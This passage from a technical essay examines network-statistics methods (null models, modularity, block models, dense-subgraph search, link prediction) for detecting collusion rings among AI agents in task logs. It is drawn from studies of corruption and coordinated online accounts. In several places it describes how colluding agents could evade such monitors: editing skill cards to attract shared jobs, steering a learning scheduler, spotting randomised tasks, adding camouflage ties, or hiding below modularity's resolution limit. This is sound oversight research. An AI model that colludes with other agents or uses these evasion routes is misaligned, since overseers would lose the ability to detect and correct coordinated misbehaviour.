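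The method was also tried on 1,829 observations of 53 preschool children at play. Three-year-olds and four-year-olds had separate rooms, and some children came only in the morning or only in the afternoon. Ruling out the combinations this made impossible cut the number of ties from 153 to 85. Agent logs have similar gaps in time. If two agents ran only during the same half of the period, and each did 100 of the 5,000 tasks in that half, they would share two tasks on average instead of one.

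Many schedulers prefer some agents for a job without excluding the others, and a list of forbidden combinations can't express that preference. In *Theory-Driven Network Backbones for Bipartite Projections*, Salamanos, Brughmans and Coscia (2026) let the analyst write a simulation of how the ties arise. They fit the simulation to the observed data, use it to generate many artificial data sets, and score each pair by how far its real similarity exceeds the simulated average. The method recovered hidden ties in synthetic data better than generic methods did, but they built those data to match its assumptions. The simulation fit real data about Roman amphorae imperfectly.

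Unlike an archaeologist, an overseer of AI agents may have the scheduler's code. If some of the scheduler's choices are random, running it many times on the same stream of jobs would give a null model with very little guesswork.

Colluding agents may have influenced the scheduler, which can hide their collusion from the null model. If two agents can edit their A2A skill cards to attract the same jobs, a null model that takes the cards as given will treat their overlap as normal. Similarly, a scheduler that learns from past results could learn to repeat a ring's pairings, and the null model would treat those as normal too. The null model should therefore include only facts that the agents can't change, such as a specialty that the deploying company assigned.

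Research on coordinated social-media accounts gives some idea of how such tests perform on known cases. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, tested accounts for unusual overlap in the posts, hashtags and links they shared, adjusting for each account's activity and each item's popularity. The adjustment made a large difference in data from a Cuban operation, where two pairs of accounts had almost the same similarity, but the less active pair had a p-value below 0.01 and the more active pair had one above 0.9.

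They then ranked accounts in nine data sets where the platform had already identified the members of an information operation. Their best variant had an average AUC of about 0.75, meaning that a randomly chosen member of an operation ranked above a randomly chosen ordinary account about three times in four. Results varied widely between operations. The ranking was nearly perfect for one Venezuelan operation, but six of the eight variants did worse than chance for one Iranian operation.

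Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their null model ignores topics and communities, so shared interests can look like coordination. This is the specialty problem again, and agents that run on the same model could add to it by behaving alike. Silva and colleagues also estimated popularity from data that may include the coordinated accounts. A ring that makes up a large share of a log would distort an overseer's null model in the same way.

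### Random assignment

An overseer who controls the scheduler can avoid much of this guesswork by assigning agents at random. For each task, the scheduler draws from all the agents qualified to do it and records who was eligible. The overseer then knows the null model because they created it. Specialties cause no trouble if the scheduler draws within each one.

But random assignment also removes most of the signal. Colluding agents that can't influence their assignments would share about as many tasks as any other agents, and would misbehave whenever the draw happened to put them together. A significant excess of shared tasks would be evidence that someone had interfered with the draw, perhaps by declining tasks, trading them or tampering with the scheduler. Counting shared tasks therefore detects only rings whose members arrange to work together.

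Neal and Neal's student clubs illustrate that shared membership is informative only if the members could have chosen otherwise. When a scheduler makes every assignment, the co-involvement graph reflects the scheduler's decisions. Some agents do choose partners, for instance by handing work to another agent or inviting one into a task. If the log recorded those choices separately from the scheduler's assignments, the overseer could graph the choices alone. That graph would be much better evidence of ties between agents, even without random assignment.

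Random assignment is more useful for comparing results. An overseer with some measure of harm, such as money lost or tests falsely marked as passed, can compare the tasks agent A did with agent B to those it did without B. Under ordinary scheduling, a difference might only mean that A and B get the hardest jobs together. Random assignment makes the two sets of tasks alike on average, except for who else worked on them.

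Randomising every task means the company gives up teams that work well. It could randomise only a tenth of the tasks, but that leaves little data for the comparison. In a specialty of 500 tasks, 50 would be random, each agent would work on ten of those, and a given pair would meet on about two. The overseer would need a log ten times as long to get 20 such meetings. The agents must also be unable to tell which tasks are random, since a ring that could tell would behave well on those.

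### What the two-mode graph is still needed for

An overseer who keeps only the projection can't run any of these tests, because the weighted co-involvement graph doesn't record how large each task was, which specialty it belonged to or how many tasks there were. Neal, Domagalski and Sagan raise this objection to filters that were designed for ordinary weighted graphs and look only at the ties. Newman's weights also can't be recovered from a simple count of shared tasks.

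The projection also makes it impossible to test whole groups. In the unspecialised log of 1,000 agents, any three given agents have an average of only 0.01 tasks in common. Suppose a ring of three works together on four tasks. Each of its pairs shares four tasks or slightly more, but so do about 8,900 innocent pairs, so a test of pairs would not single out the ring. Chance would produce a trio with four tasks in common in fewer than one log in ten, even with 166 million possible trios, which makes the ring as a group nearly as conspicuous as a pair with ten shared tasks.

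Testing groups calls for a hypergraph, in which a single tie can join any number of nodes. Each task is then one tie among all the agents that worked on it. *A statistical perspective on higher-order interactions modeling* (Matias, 2026) reviews the statistical models for such data. *Detecting informative higher-order interactions in statistically validated hypergraphs* (Musciotto, Battiston and Mantegna, 2021) extends the test for pairs to whole groups and keeps the groups that occur more often than a random null model predicts.

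Their method looks for groups of a specific size, which is awkward when the same few agents keep working alongside different outsiders, as A and B did. *Identifying maximal sets of significantly interacting nodes in higher-order networks* (2022) presents a method for this situation that searches for a core of nodes recurring inside larger groups with occasional extra members. It was highly effective on artificial data with such cores.

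There are more than eight trillion possible groups of five among 1,000 agents, so in practice an overseer would test only groups that have appeared together at least once. Group tests need the right null model as much as pair tests do. With 20 specialties, any three agents in the same specialty share four tasks on average, so the trio that looked conspicuous would be ordinary.

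## Finding groups with modularity and its alternatives

A ring of five agents contains ten pairs, so an overseer who tests one pair at a time has to combine the flagged pairs into a ring afterwards. Community detection divides the whole graph into groups at once, usually by looking for the division with the highest modularity, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with the Brazilian network.

### How modularity scores a division

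Modularity is a sum over groups, which Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write in a form equivalent to this:

Q = sum over groups of [ e/m − (K/2m)² ]

Here m is the total weight of all ties in the graph, e is the total weight of the ties inside the group, and K is the group's total degree (the sum of its members' tie weights). A tie inside the group counts twice towards K, and a tie that leaves it counts once.

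The term e/m is the share of all ties that fall inside the group, and (K/2m)² is the share expected there by chance. Suppose we cut every tie in half and rejoin the 2m loose ends at random. Each end belongs to the group with probability K/2m, so both ends of a tie do with probability (K/2m)². This null model preserves each agent's number of ties, but it ignores the tasks that created them.

In the six-agent example, m is 13. A and B each have degree 6, C and E each have degree 4, and D and F each have degree 3.

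| Group | e | K | e/m | (K/2m)² | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A,B,D} | 5 | 15 | 0.385 | 0.333 | 0.052 |
| {C,E,F} | 3 | 11 | 0.231 | 0.179 | 0.052 |

The total is about 0.10, the highest score among the 203 possible divisions of six agents. D is in a group with A and B even though it worked with them only once. C and E also worked with them once, but they have stronger ties in the other group. If an overseer flagged {A,B,D}, D would come under suspicion mainly because it had fewer other partners.

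Nobody can score every division of a large graph. The most popular algorithms, according to McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, include Louvain and Leiden. Louvain works in three steps:

1. Put every agent in a group of its own.
2. Go through the agents one at a time and move each into whichever neighbouring group raises the score most. Continue until no move helps.
3. Treat each group as a single node and repeat, until the score stops rising.

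The algorithm takes the six agents in alphabetical order, starting from a score of −0.18. A joins B, C joins F, D joins A and B, and E joins C and F, which raises the score to 0.10. Merging the two groups would lower it to zero, so the algorithm stops.

Louvain sometimes produces communities that are internally disconnected. Leiden prevents this with an extra step that can split groups before merging them into nodes. Neither algorithm guarantees the best division.

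### What the Brazilian score shows

Ribeiro and colleagues used a method that Guimerà and Amaral had developed for biochemical data in *Functional cartography of complex metabolic networks*. It maximises modularity by simulated annealing, a slower search that initially accepts some moves that lower the score, so that it doesn't get stuck on a poor division. The method divided the participants in the 65 Brazilian scandals into 27 communities, with a modularity of 0.74. Randomised versions of the network averaged 0.201, so they concluded that the communities were statistically significant.

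A network that links people involved in the same scandal would have high modularity even if nobody ever offended twice. Fortunato and Barthélemy show that k separate cliques of equal size score 1 − 1/k, which is 0.985 for 65 cliques. The largest Brazilian scandal alone supplied 30% of the ties, but even allowing for this, 65 scandals with no participants in common would score just under 0.9. That is higher than the real network's 0.74, although a network with no repeat offenders contains no rings.

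The comparison with 0.201 depends on how Ribeiro and colleagues randomised the network, which they don't describe. They seem to have rewired individual ties in the projection, because 0.201 is close to the highest modularity expected in a random graph with similar degrees. *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* finds that this value scales with the average of the square root of the degree, divided by the average degree, with a constant close to one. The degrees in the Brazilian network are roughly exponentially distributed with an average of 17.6, so the formula gives about 0.21.

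*A Big World Inside Small-World Networks* describes this kind of rewiring. The analyst picks two ties at random, say 1–2 and 3–4, replaces them with 1–3 and 2–4, and repeats this many times. Everyone keeps the same number of ties, but almost all the cliques disappear. If Ribeiro and colleagues rewired their graph this way, they compared a graph built from cliques with graphs that had almost none, and the high score would mostly reflect how they built the graph.

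A fairer test would shuffle who took part in which scandal, keeping each scandal's size and each person's number of scandals. Every random version would still consist of 65 cliques joined by about 57 repeat offenders. On a rough estimate, even grouping people by their largest scandal would score between 0.6 and 0.7, so most of the gap between 0.201 and 0.74 would disappear.

### Why small groups vanish in large graphs

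Ribeiro and colleagues also inferred from the low number of communities that some scandals were similar enough to count as one. But modularity can merge small groups even when they aren't similar.

Suppose two groups have total degrees K1 and K2, with ties of total weight x between them. Merging them brings those ties inside, which adds x/m to the score. It also changes the chance term from (K1/2m)² + (K2/2m)² to ((K1 + K2)/2m)², which subtracts K1K2/2m². The merger therefore raises the score whenever

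x > K1K2/2m.

The right-hand side is the number of ties expected by chance between the groups, and it shrinks as the graph grows. In a graph with 500,000 ties, 2m is a million. If both groups have a total degree below 1,000, the expected number is less than one, so a single tie is enough to merge them, an effect called the **resolution limit**.

The Brazilian network has m = 3,549 ties. Two scandals of seven people each might have one person in common and no other ties. If that person is placed in the first scandal's community, six ties link it to the second, compared with 0.24 expected by chance. Merging the two scandals into one community therefore raises modularity. The same is true for any two scandals of equal size with up to 19 people each, so one shared participant is enough for most pairs of scandals to be grouped as one.

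Another 13 of the 27 communities were the separate components outside the largest one. McDiarmid and Skerman prove that the best division never splits a component with fewer than √(2m) ties, which is 84 here. Those 13 components averaged about 19 ties, so most of them would have stayed whole however many scandals they contained.

The number of communities also depends on the method. Martins and colleagues used Infomap, which finds groups where a random walker on the graph tends to stay. They found 0.62 communities per scandal in Brazil, or about 40 communities instead of 27, although they report that modularity gave similar results.

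The resolution limit can hide a whole ring from an overseer. Suppose 10,000 agents have 100 ties each, which makes 500,000 ties in all, and five of the agents form a ring. The ring has a total degree of 500, with ten ties among its members and 480 to other agents. If 240 of those 480 go to a specialty of 500 agents, when only 25 would be expected by chance, maximizing modularity puts the ring inside the specialty.

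Stronger ties inside the ring barely help, because they enter the merging rule only through K1. Each pair in this ring would need to share more than 200 tasks before modularity kept the ring separate from that specialty.

*The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) gives a cleaner example. It arranges 24 cliques of five nodes in a circle, with one tie between neighbouring cliques. Modularity is 0.8674 when each clique is its own community, but 0.8712 when the cliques are merged in pairs. By the paper's formula, a circle of 1,000 such cliques would have the highest modularity with ten cliques in each community, so an investigator looking for one group of five would get a group of fifty.

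Some versions of modularity have a resolution parameter that can be raised to favour smaller communities. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, show that raising it also splits large communities that should stay whole. When community sizes vary widely, no setting avoids both merging small communities and splitting large ones. An overseer who raised the parameter enough to isolate a five-agent ring could also break up ordinary departments and create many false flags.

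The Constant Potts Model replaces the chance term with a fixed density. It merges two groups if more than a chosen fraction of the possible ties between them exist. If that fraction is one half, two five-agent groups merge only when at least 13 of the 25 possible ties exist, however large the graph is. *From Leiden to Pleasure Island* (2025) explains that a method free of the resolution limit groups part of the graph the same way whether it analyses that part separately or within the whole graph.

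But someone has to choose the density threshold. In a co-involvement graph, the agents on each task form a clique, so a strict threshold may mostly return the membership lists of individual tasks.

A ring member may also belong to an ordinary team, so the method should allow communities to overlap. *Quality, Stability, and Selection* (2026) tests four scores for overlapping communities on four-node cliques arranged in a circle and finds the resolution limit in all of them. On 27 of 32 test graphs, a measure meant to avoid the limit gave a single community containing every node a score at least as high as that of the real groups.

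### Communities without rings

Even a graph with no real groups can have a high modularity. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* showed that random graphs contain pockets that are denser than average by chance, and an algorithm that searches for the best division will find them.

Fortunato and Barthélemy mention that a score above 0.3 or 0.4 usually indicates real communities, but by the scaling formula above, a purely random graph reaches about 0.3 with ten ties per node and nearly 0.5 with four. McDiarmid and Skerman warn against comparing a graph's best division with a random division of the same graph. A random division has a negative expected score, so almost any graph would pass that test. The right comparison is with the best divisions of random graphs.

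Many other divisions may also score as high as the best one, or nearly as high. Morea (2026), in *Partition Space Maps for Community Detection*, scores all 877 divisions of a small graph in which one node connects two triangles. Two divisions tie for the highest modularity, 0.3672, one placing the connecting node with the left triangle and the other with the right. Giving that node its own community scores 0.3516. If one triangle were a collusive group, modularity wouldn't show whether the connecting agent belonged to it.

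The number of groupings that score close to the best grows quickly. Good and colleagues consider a graph with 20 clear groups of similar size. Merging two of them lowers the score by at most 0.005, and there are at least 2¹⁹, or about 520,000, ways to merge groups that are already connected. Because each merger lowers the score only slightly, many combinations of mergers come close to the best score.

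An overseer can run the algorithm repeatedly and check which agents always end up together. Morea ran Louvain several times on a random graph and got different divisions, while every run on a circle of cliques gave the same division. Disagreement between runs is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because the resolution limit might make every run merge the same two groups.

Small errors in the log can also change the communities. McDiarmid and Skerman describe a component made of two equal groups joined by a single tie. If the component has fewer than √(2m) ties, the best division keeps it whole. Removing that one tie would split the groups into separate communities, though the overall score would hardly change. One wrong entry in a task log could therefore put several agents in the same community as a suspected ring.

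*A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) argues that the resolution limit and the many divisions with nearly equal scores call for careful interpretation but don't invalidate modularity. That is reasonable for someone who wants a rough map of which agents work together, but it is a poor defence of using modularity to detect collusion. Modularity assigns every agent to some community, and the highest-scoring division never leaves an agent alone if it has any ties, so belonging to a community is no reason for suspicion.

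### Block models

An analyst using a stochastic block model can find that a graph has no groups. The model assigns every node to a group and gives each pair of groups a probability that their members are tied. Fitting it means finding the groups that best explain the observed ties.

*Community detection in networks* (2016) proves that maximising modularity, with the right resolution parameter, is equivalent to fitting a restricted block model. In that model, all groups have the same rate of internal ties and all pairs of groups have the same rate of ties between them, after adjusting for how many ties each node has. This might suit a company with similar departments, but it fits badly when one small ring is much more tightly connected than everyone else.

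*Bayesian stochastic blockmodeling* (2017) removes the restriction and chooses the number of groups by **description length**, which is the number of bits needed to write down the model plus the number needed to write down the graph once the model is known. An extra group is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of the graph by more bits than it adds to the description of the model. On a graph linking American college football teams that had played each other, the method found ten groups, which closely matched the real conferences. On a randomised version of the graph, it put every team in one group.

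This protection against false groups makes small real groups harder to find. The basic method merged 64 separate ten-node cliques into 32 pairs. The maximum number of groups it can distinguish grows only with √N, where N is the number of nodes. A nested version, which fits another block model to the groups, found all 64 cliques, and its limit grows with N/log N.

A rough calculation illustrates this for one ring among 10,000 agents with 100 ties each. Any two agents have a 1% chance of being tied, so each tie takes about 6.6 bits to record. Giving a five-agent ring its own group would save 66 bits, because its ten internal ties would then take almost none to record. But specifying the five members takes 60 bits, and recording the group's size and tie rates takes about 50 more, so the basic method would ignore the ring. A seven-agent ring saves 140 bits and uses about 130, so it would be only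 just worth describing. If the model also counts how many tasks each pair shares, a smaller ring that worked together often could be worth describing too.

The plain model can also sort agents by how busy they are. On a 2004 network of American political blogs, a two-group version separated heavily linked blogs from lightly linked ones instead of dividing them by political side. To fix this, Karrer and Newman designed a degree-corrected model that gives each node its own activity level. Agent logs probably need the same correction, because otherwise the model could group a popular tool-using agent with other popular agents it seldom worked with.

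### Grouping agents and tasks together

Modularity also has a two-mode version, whose communities contain both agents and tasks. For each community, the analyst takes the share of all participations that fall inside it and subtracts the share expected by chance. The chance share is the total number of participations by the community's agents times the total size of its tasks, divided by the square of the number of participations in the whole record.

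The six-agent log has 14 participations. Its best two-mode division has three communities:

- A and B, with T1, T2 and T4
- C and E, with T3
- D and F, with T5

Ten participations fall inside these communities, so the score is 10/14 − (6 × 9 + 4 × 3 + 4 × 2)/14², or 0.34. D is no longer grouped with A and B, which are now the only agents in their community. The three tasks in that community are the ones A and B shared. An investigator also gets a list of tasks to examine, which the projection doesn't provide.

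*Modularity in Protein Complex and Drug Interactions Reveals New Polypharmacological Properties* notes that several earlier works found modularity more reliable on the two-mode graph. It also compares the projection onto drugs with networks randomised by shuffling the two-mode graph while keeping both sets of totals. The projection had a modularity of 0.78, against 0.15 for the randomised networks. Modularity can therefore be much higher than in randomised networks even under a stricter test than the one the Brazilian score appears to have passed.

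The two-mode score still compares each community with the whole log, so it keeps the resolution limit. It also still assigns every agent to a community. A two-mode block model fitted by minimizing description length handles this second problem better. It groups agents separately from tasks and can put all the agents in a single group.

Hypergraph block models let the probability of a task depend on the groups of everyone in it. They could distinguish five agents who repeatedly work as one team from five who only work in pairs.

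### Searching for one dense group

An overseer who suspects a single ring can use a dense-subgraph search, which returns one group instead of sorting every agent into groups. A simple version repeatedly removes the agent with the fewest ties, then keeps the set from any stage that had the most ties per member.

This search would fail on raw ties. Each member of a ring of five has at most four ties inside it, while the average agent in the 10,000-agent graph has 100 ties in total, so the search would return nearly everyone. It has to score ties in excess of what chance predicts. Researchers on online fraud have also built versions that resist camouflage, in which guilty accounts add ties to innocent ones to hide.

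The theory of planted subgraphs addresses how small a group any method could find. It starts with a graph whose ties are independent and random, adds ties within a hidden group, and works out when any method could detect the addition. *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (Elimelech and Huleihel, 2025) shows that in dense graphs, three features of the hidden group determine whether it is detectable: its number of ties, how many of them its best-connected member has, and the density of its densest part.

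The 10,000-agent example is much sparser, and of the same three features, only density would help an overseer find a ring of five. The ring adds at most ten ties to a total of 500,000, which varies by about 700 by chance. Each member gains up to four ties on top of about 100, where a difference of ten would be ordinary. Chance alone would produce around 400 cliques of four agents, but a clique of five would appear in fewer than one random graph in a hundred. A fully connected ring of five should therefore stand out, and a computer could list every such clique quickly because each agent has so few ties.

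The search can find a smaller ring than the block model can, because it looks for only one pattern and doesn't have to describe the rest of the graph.

Denser graphs hide much larger groups. In the standard planted clique problem, half of all pairs are tied. Kunisky and Mao (2026) explain in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* that an exhaustive search can find a hidden clique once it has more than about 2 log₂ n members, where n is the number of nodes (about 27 members for 10,000 agents). But that search would take far too long, and no known fast algorithm works for cliques much smaller than √n.

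Kunisky and Mao improved on the fast algorithms for finding cliques. Among n agents, an earlier method could find cliques of about 0.61√n, and one of theirs can find cliques of about 0.33√n. With 10,000 agents, those sizes are 61 and 33. Their approach can find even smaller cliques if it runs for longer. With a million agents, exhaustive search can find a clique of 40, while their 0.33√n method needs one of about 330. A ring between those sizes would be detectable in principle, but finding it could take an impractical amount of computing.

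These limits are a strong reason to remove weak ties first. In the unspecialised log of 1,000 agents, 63% of innocent pairs share at least one task, so a small clique in the raw graph would not be evidence of collusion. If the overseer keeps only pairs that share five or more tasks, about 1,600 innocent ties remain among 499,500 pairs. Four innocent agents would then almost never all be tied to one another by chance.

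A ring of four whose pairs each shared five tasks would therefore stand out, even though a pair needs ten shared tasks to be flagged alone. This search could also find a ring that operates in changing pairs, which a test for whole teams would miss, because the members wouldn't all have to work on the same task.

The calculation assumes a background without specialties. In the specialised log, a threshold of five would keep nearly every tie between agents in the same specialty and produce enormous cliques of innocent agents. Each task also creates several ties at once, so ties are not independent, and the published limits are probably optimistic for a raw co-involvement graph.

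An overseer may also detect that a group exists without being able to identify its members. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) studies this problem for hidden groups that are much larger than √n but still a small part of the graph. With n = 10,000 agents, that means groups of well over 100. If such a group coordinated only slightly more than chance predicts, the total number of ties could be suspiciously high even though no member looked unusual. The overseer could change how the scheduler assigns work, but would not know which agents to investigate.

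## Predicting who will act together next

An overseer who wants to anticipate a ring's next pairing could try link prediction, which ranks pairs that have no tie yet by how likely they are to form one. Researchers have tested it on the corruption data three times and reported accuracies of up to 99%, but an investigator who acted on the predictions would be right far less often.

### Four scores for a pair

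Most scores assume that two agents with partners in common are likely to become partners themselves. An agent's partners are the agents it has ties to, and k(z) is the number of partners that agent z has. Kalyani, Mathi and Sett (2025), in *Evaluating link prediction*, define three scores that depend only on common partners:

- **Common neighbours:** the number of partners that x and y have in common
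- **Adamic–Adar:** the sum of 1/log k(z) over their common partners z
- **Resource allocation:** the sum of 1/k(z) over their common partners z

Adamic–Adar and resource allocation both give a common partner less weight the more ties it has. A common partner with 10 ties counts twice as much as one with 100 under Adamic–Adar, and ten times as much under resource allocation.

**Rooted PageRank** also takes longer paths into account. A walker starts at x and at each step follows a random tie with probability d, usually 0.85, or else jumps back to x. The score of y is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run:

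π(y) = (1 − d)·[y = x] + d × sum over y's partners z of π(z)/k(z)

The bracket is 1 for the starting agent and 0 for everyone else.

Suppose the overseer of the six-agent log scores the seven pairs that have no tie after task T3, then waits for T4 and T5. The walker starts at the first agent named.

| Pair | Common neighbours | Adamic–Adar | Resource allocation | Rooted PageRank | Tied later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
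| D–C | 2 | 1.82 | 0.67 | 0.18 | No |
| A–E, B–E | 1 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.08 | Yes, in T4 |
| A–F, B–F | 1 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.08 | No |
| D–E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | No |
| D–F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | Yes, in T5 |

All four scores rank C and D first, but they never work together. D and F do work together, although they had no partner in common. The table leaves out A and B, the possible ring, because they were already linked.

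### Scores learned from the graph

Instead of choosing a formula, an analyst can train a program to tell tied pairs from untied ones. Lopes, da Cunha and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Partners in Criminal Networks*, did this with node2vec:

1. Start ten short random walks from every person in the graph.
2. Give each person a vector (here a list of 256 numbers), and adjust the vectors until people who appear close together in the walks have similar ones.
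3. Describe a pair by combining the two vectors, for instance by multiplying them number by number.
4. Train a simple classifier on the combined vectors of tied pairs and of an equal number of untied pairs.

GraphSAGE is a neural network that builds each vector from the vectors of a node's partners. Ribeiro, Lopes and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Criminal Networks*, used it as follows:

1. Start each person with their node2vec vector.
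2. Average the vectors of a sample of the person's partners.
3. Put this average next to the person's own vector, multiply the result by a table of learned weights, and set negative numbers to zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 once, so that partners of partners also have an influence.
5. Join the vectors of two people and pass them through further layers, which output a probability that the two have a tie.

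Training adjusts all the weights together to separate true pairs from false ones, whereas node2vec fixes its vectors before the classifier trains on any pairs.

### The top ten predictions of 2018

In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues tried 11 methods on the Brazilian network. For each year from 2005 to 2013, they used each method to rank the pairs of people not yet linked, using only the scandals known by then. They then checked how many of each method's top ten pairs later appeared in a scandal together.

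| Method | Correct among the top ten |
|---|---|
| SimRank, rooted PageRank, resource allocation | slightly over 25% |
| Jaccard, cosine, association strength | about 13% |
| Degree product | 8% |
| Adamic–Adar, common neighbours, Katz, hierarchical random graph | 0% |
| Random choice | 0.2% |

SimRank measures how soon two random walkers starting from the two people would meet. The degree product, also known as preferential attachment, multiplies the two people's numbers of partners, regardless of who those partners are.

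Being right a quarter of the time is a good result when random guesses would be right 0.2% of the time. Ribeiro and colleagues think the true accuracy is probably higher, because some predicted partners may appear together in scandals that were discovered after 2014 or are still undiscovered. They also acknowledge that nearly three-quarters of the top predictions were wrong.

The differences between methods are harder to trust. Adamic–Adar and resource allocation differ only in how strongly they discount well-connected partners, yet resource allocation was correct about 23 times out of 90 and Adamic–Adar never was. The structure of the data may explain part of this. If two scandals of ten people have one person in common, and everyone else was in only one of them, the other nine from each scandal form 81 unlinked pairs with the same score, so a method's ten picks can all come from the same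 two scandals.

A correct prediction could also count several times. A pair that first appeared together in 2012 could be in the top ten every year from 2005 to 2011, so the 23 successes might come from only a few scandals.

### Deleted ties and future ties

Lopes and colleagues ran two kinds of test. In one, they deleted 10% of the ties at random and tested whether the classifier could tell them from false pairs. In the other, they built the graph up to a given year and did the same with ties that formed later between people already in it. Both tests used equal numbers of ties and false pairs, so guessing would be right half the time. The GraphSAGE study ran the same tests, but deleted 20% of the ties.

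| | node2vec, 2022 | GraphSAGE, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted ties, Spain | 98% | 99% |
| Deleted ties, Brazil | 96% | 98% |
| Future ties, Spain | about 80% | about 90% |
| Future ties, Brazil | about 65% | about 80% |

The Brazilian figure for node2vec applies only after 2003. Before that, the classifier did no better than guessing.

The accuracy figures for future ties are probably somewhat too high. In 2023, Ribeiro and colleagues tried nine vector lengths, from 4 to 1,024 numbers, and the accuracies of 90% and 80% come from the length that did best on the test pairs in each country. Lopes and colleagues likewise chose the way of combining vectors that gave the highest accuracy in each country.

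These tests also cover only pairs in which both people are already known, which leaves out most of what an investigator would like to predict. Prates and colleagues argue that repeat offenders mostly worked with newcomers, and that no method can name a partner who isn't in the graph yet.

In the 2023 study, Ribeiro and colleagues also tried to predict which people would offend again, and were about 80% accurate with the longer vectors. In one run on the Brazilian network of 2011, the model identified everyone who did not reoffend but missed a quarter of those who did. It missed some repeat offenders in every year tested, in both countries. They conclude that the structure of the network can't fully explain repeat offending, and suggest adding information such as party or location.

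People who have been in only one scandal, and the same one, have exactly the same ties, so the graph's structure alone can't show which of them will take part in another. A model can still learn that some scandals produce more repeat offenders than others.

### Why a deleted tie is easy to recover

A scandal with ten people creates 45 ties, one for each pair. If someone deletes the tie between two of them, the other eight remain their common partners. If 10% of all ties are deleted at random, each of the eight has an 81% chance of still being tied to both, so the pair keeps about 6.5 common partners on average. Two people picked at random from the whole country usually have none.

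The classifier therefore needs to learn little more than to predict a tie between any two offenders with a partner in common. On a rough estimate from the number of repeat offenders, about 3% of untied pairs in Spain have a common partner, so this rule alone would be right about 98% of the time, which is what node2vec achieved.

Lopes and colleagues saw the effect of this redundancy. Accuracy on the corruption networks hardly changed when they built the vectors from only 60% of the training ties, and they attributed this to the networks being sets of complete graphs. On a Brazilian police intelligence network, where ties follow more complex patterns, node2vec recovered deleted ties with 87% accuracy and GraphSAGE with 73%.

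An agent log has the same redundancy, because every task links all its members to one another. A fair test has to remove whole tasks, along with every tie that only those tasks created. Boudourides (2026) followed this principle in *Missing Links in Public Email and Covert Networks*, hiding 30% of the groups in six networks of terrorist cells and gangs, along with the pairwise evidence that came with those groups. Adamic–Adar's AUC (the chance that a true pair outranks a false one) ranged from 0.58 to 0.90. These figures are rough because the networks had only 9 to 50 people each.

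Boudourides also tried to predict whole groups. Averaging the Adamic–Adar scores of a group's pairs gave AUCs of 0.61 to 0.71, and a neural network designed for groups reached 0.65 to 0.85. These results are encouraging for an overseer who cares about teams, but the false groups used for comparison were random sets of people, which seldom resemble a real team.

Future ties can be easier to predict than deleted ones. Kalyani and colleagues compared the two on nine networks with dates, choosing false pairs that were as far apart in the graph as the true ones. Predictions were better for future ties on nearly all the networks, the opposite of the result on the corruption data. The methods also ranked so differently on the two kinds of prediction that a test on deleted ties was a poor guide to which method would best predict future ones. An overseer who wants forecasts should therefore test methods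 on later tasks.

### From 90% accuracy to 360,000 false flags

Tests with equal numbers of true and false pairs don't reflect how rare future ties are. The 2,695 people in the Spanish network form about 3.63 million pairs, and only 27,545 have a tie, leaving 3.6 million untied. The 2023 study puts the number of future ties in the hundreds. Suppose there are 500, and that the model correctly classifies 90% of true pairs and 90% of false ones.

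| | Pairs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Will have a tie | 500 | 450 |
| Won't have a tie | 3,602,120 | 360,212 |

Only about one flag in 800 is correct. In the balanced test, about nine in ten of the same model's flags would have been correct. The model's error rates haven't changed, but there are now about 7,200 false pairs for every true one.

The model still helps, since a flagged pair is nine times as likely as a random one to form a tie, but 360,000 pairs are too many to investigate. In one example run from the 2023 study, on the 2014 Spanish network, the model found every future tie and wrongly flagged 7% of the false pairs, though this pattern did not hold across other runs and years. Even at that run's rates, the model would flag 500 pairs correctly and about 252,000 wrongly.

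For half of its flags to be right, the model could wrongly flag only about one in 8,000 false pairs. A balanced test with 500 false pairs is too small to measure such a low rate. Even if the model made no mistakes on those pairs, its true error rate could be as high as 0.6% (upper limit at 95% confidence), which would mean up to 21,600 false flags.

An investigator would do better to ignore the yes-or-no answers and look only at the highest-scoring pairs, as the 2018 test did. Its accuracy of 25%, though much lower than 90%, is better evidence that the predictions could be useful, because it measures how many of the leads would be right. The two later studies don't report this measure.

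### What the benchmarks reward

Another flaw of balanced tests is that a method can score well just by predicting ties between busy nodes. *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* (Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on 90 graphs. The true pairs in a test come from a random sample of ties, so a node with 50 ties is 50 times as likely to turn up in that sample as a node with one. The false pairs come from a random sample of nodes, which doesn't favour busy ones.

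The degree product scores a pair of nodes by multiplying the number of links each has. It had an average AUC of 0.83 and ranked 13th of 26 methods, ahead of several neural networks. When Aiyappa and colleagues chose false pairs whose nodes had as many links as those in the true pairs, its AUC fell to 0.54 and it ranked last. The same change moved node2vec from 17th to 5th.

The bias grows as the number of ties per node becomes more unequal. If the logarithm of the number of ties follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, their formula for the degree product's AUC simplifies to Φ(σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0, all nodes have the same number of ties and the AUC is 0.5. With σ = 1, about two-thirds of nodes have between 0.37 and 2.7 times the median number of ties, and the AUC is 0.84. Many agent logs are probably at least this unequal.

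Two later studies found the same thing. On a graph of links between dark-web sites, *Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs* (2026) reports that a score based only on degree fell from 0.976 to 0.550 when the false pairs were matched on degree. In *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) found that such a score fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across eight networks, while resource allocation fell only from 0.92 to 0.85. Their own method, which adds a measure of each node's importance to resource allocation, beat plain resource allocation on average in the usual test but lost to it on all eight networks after matching.

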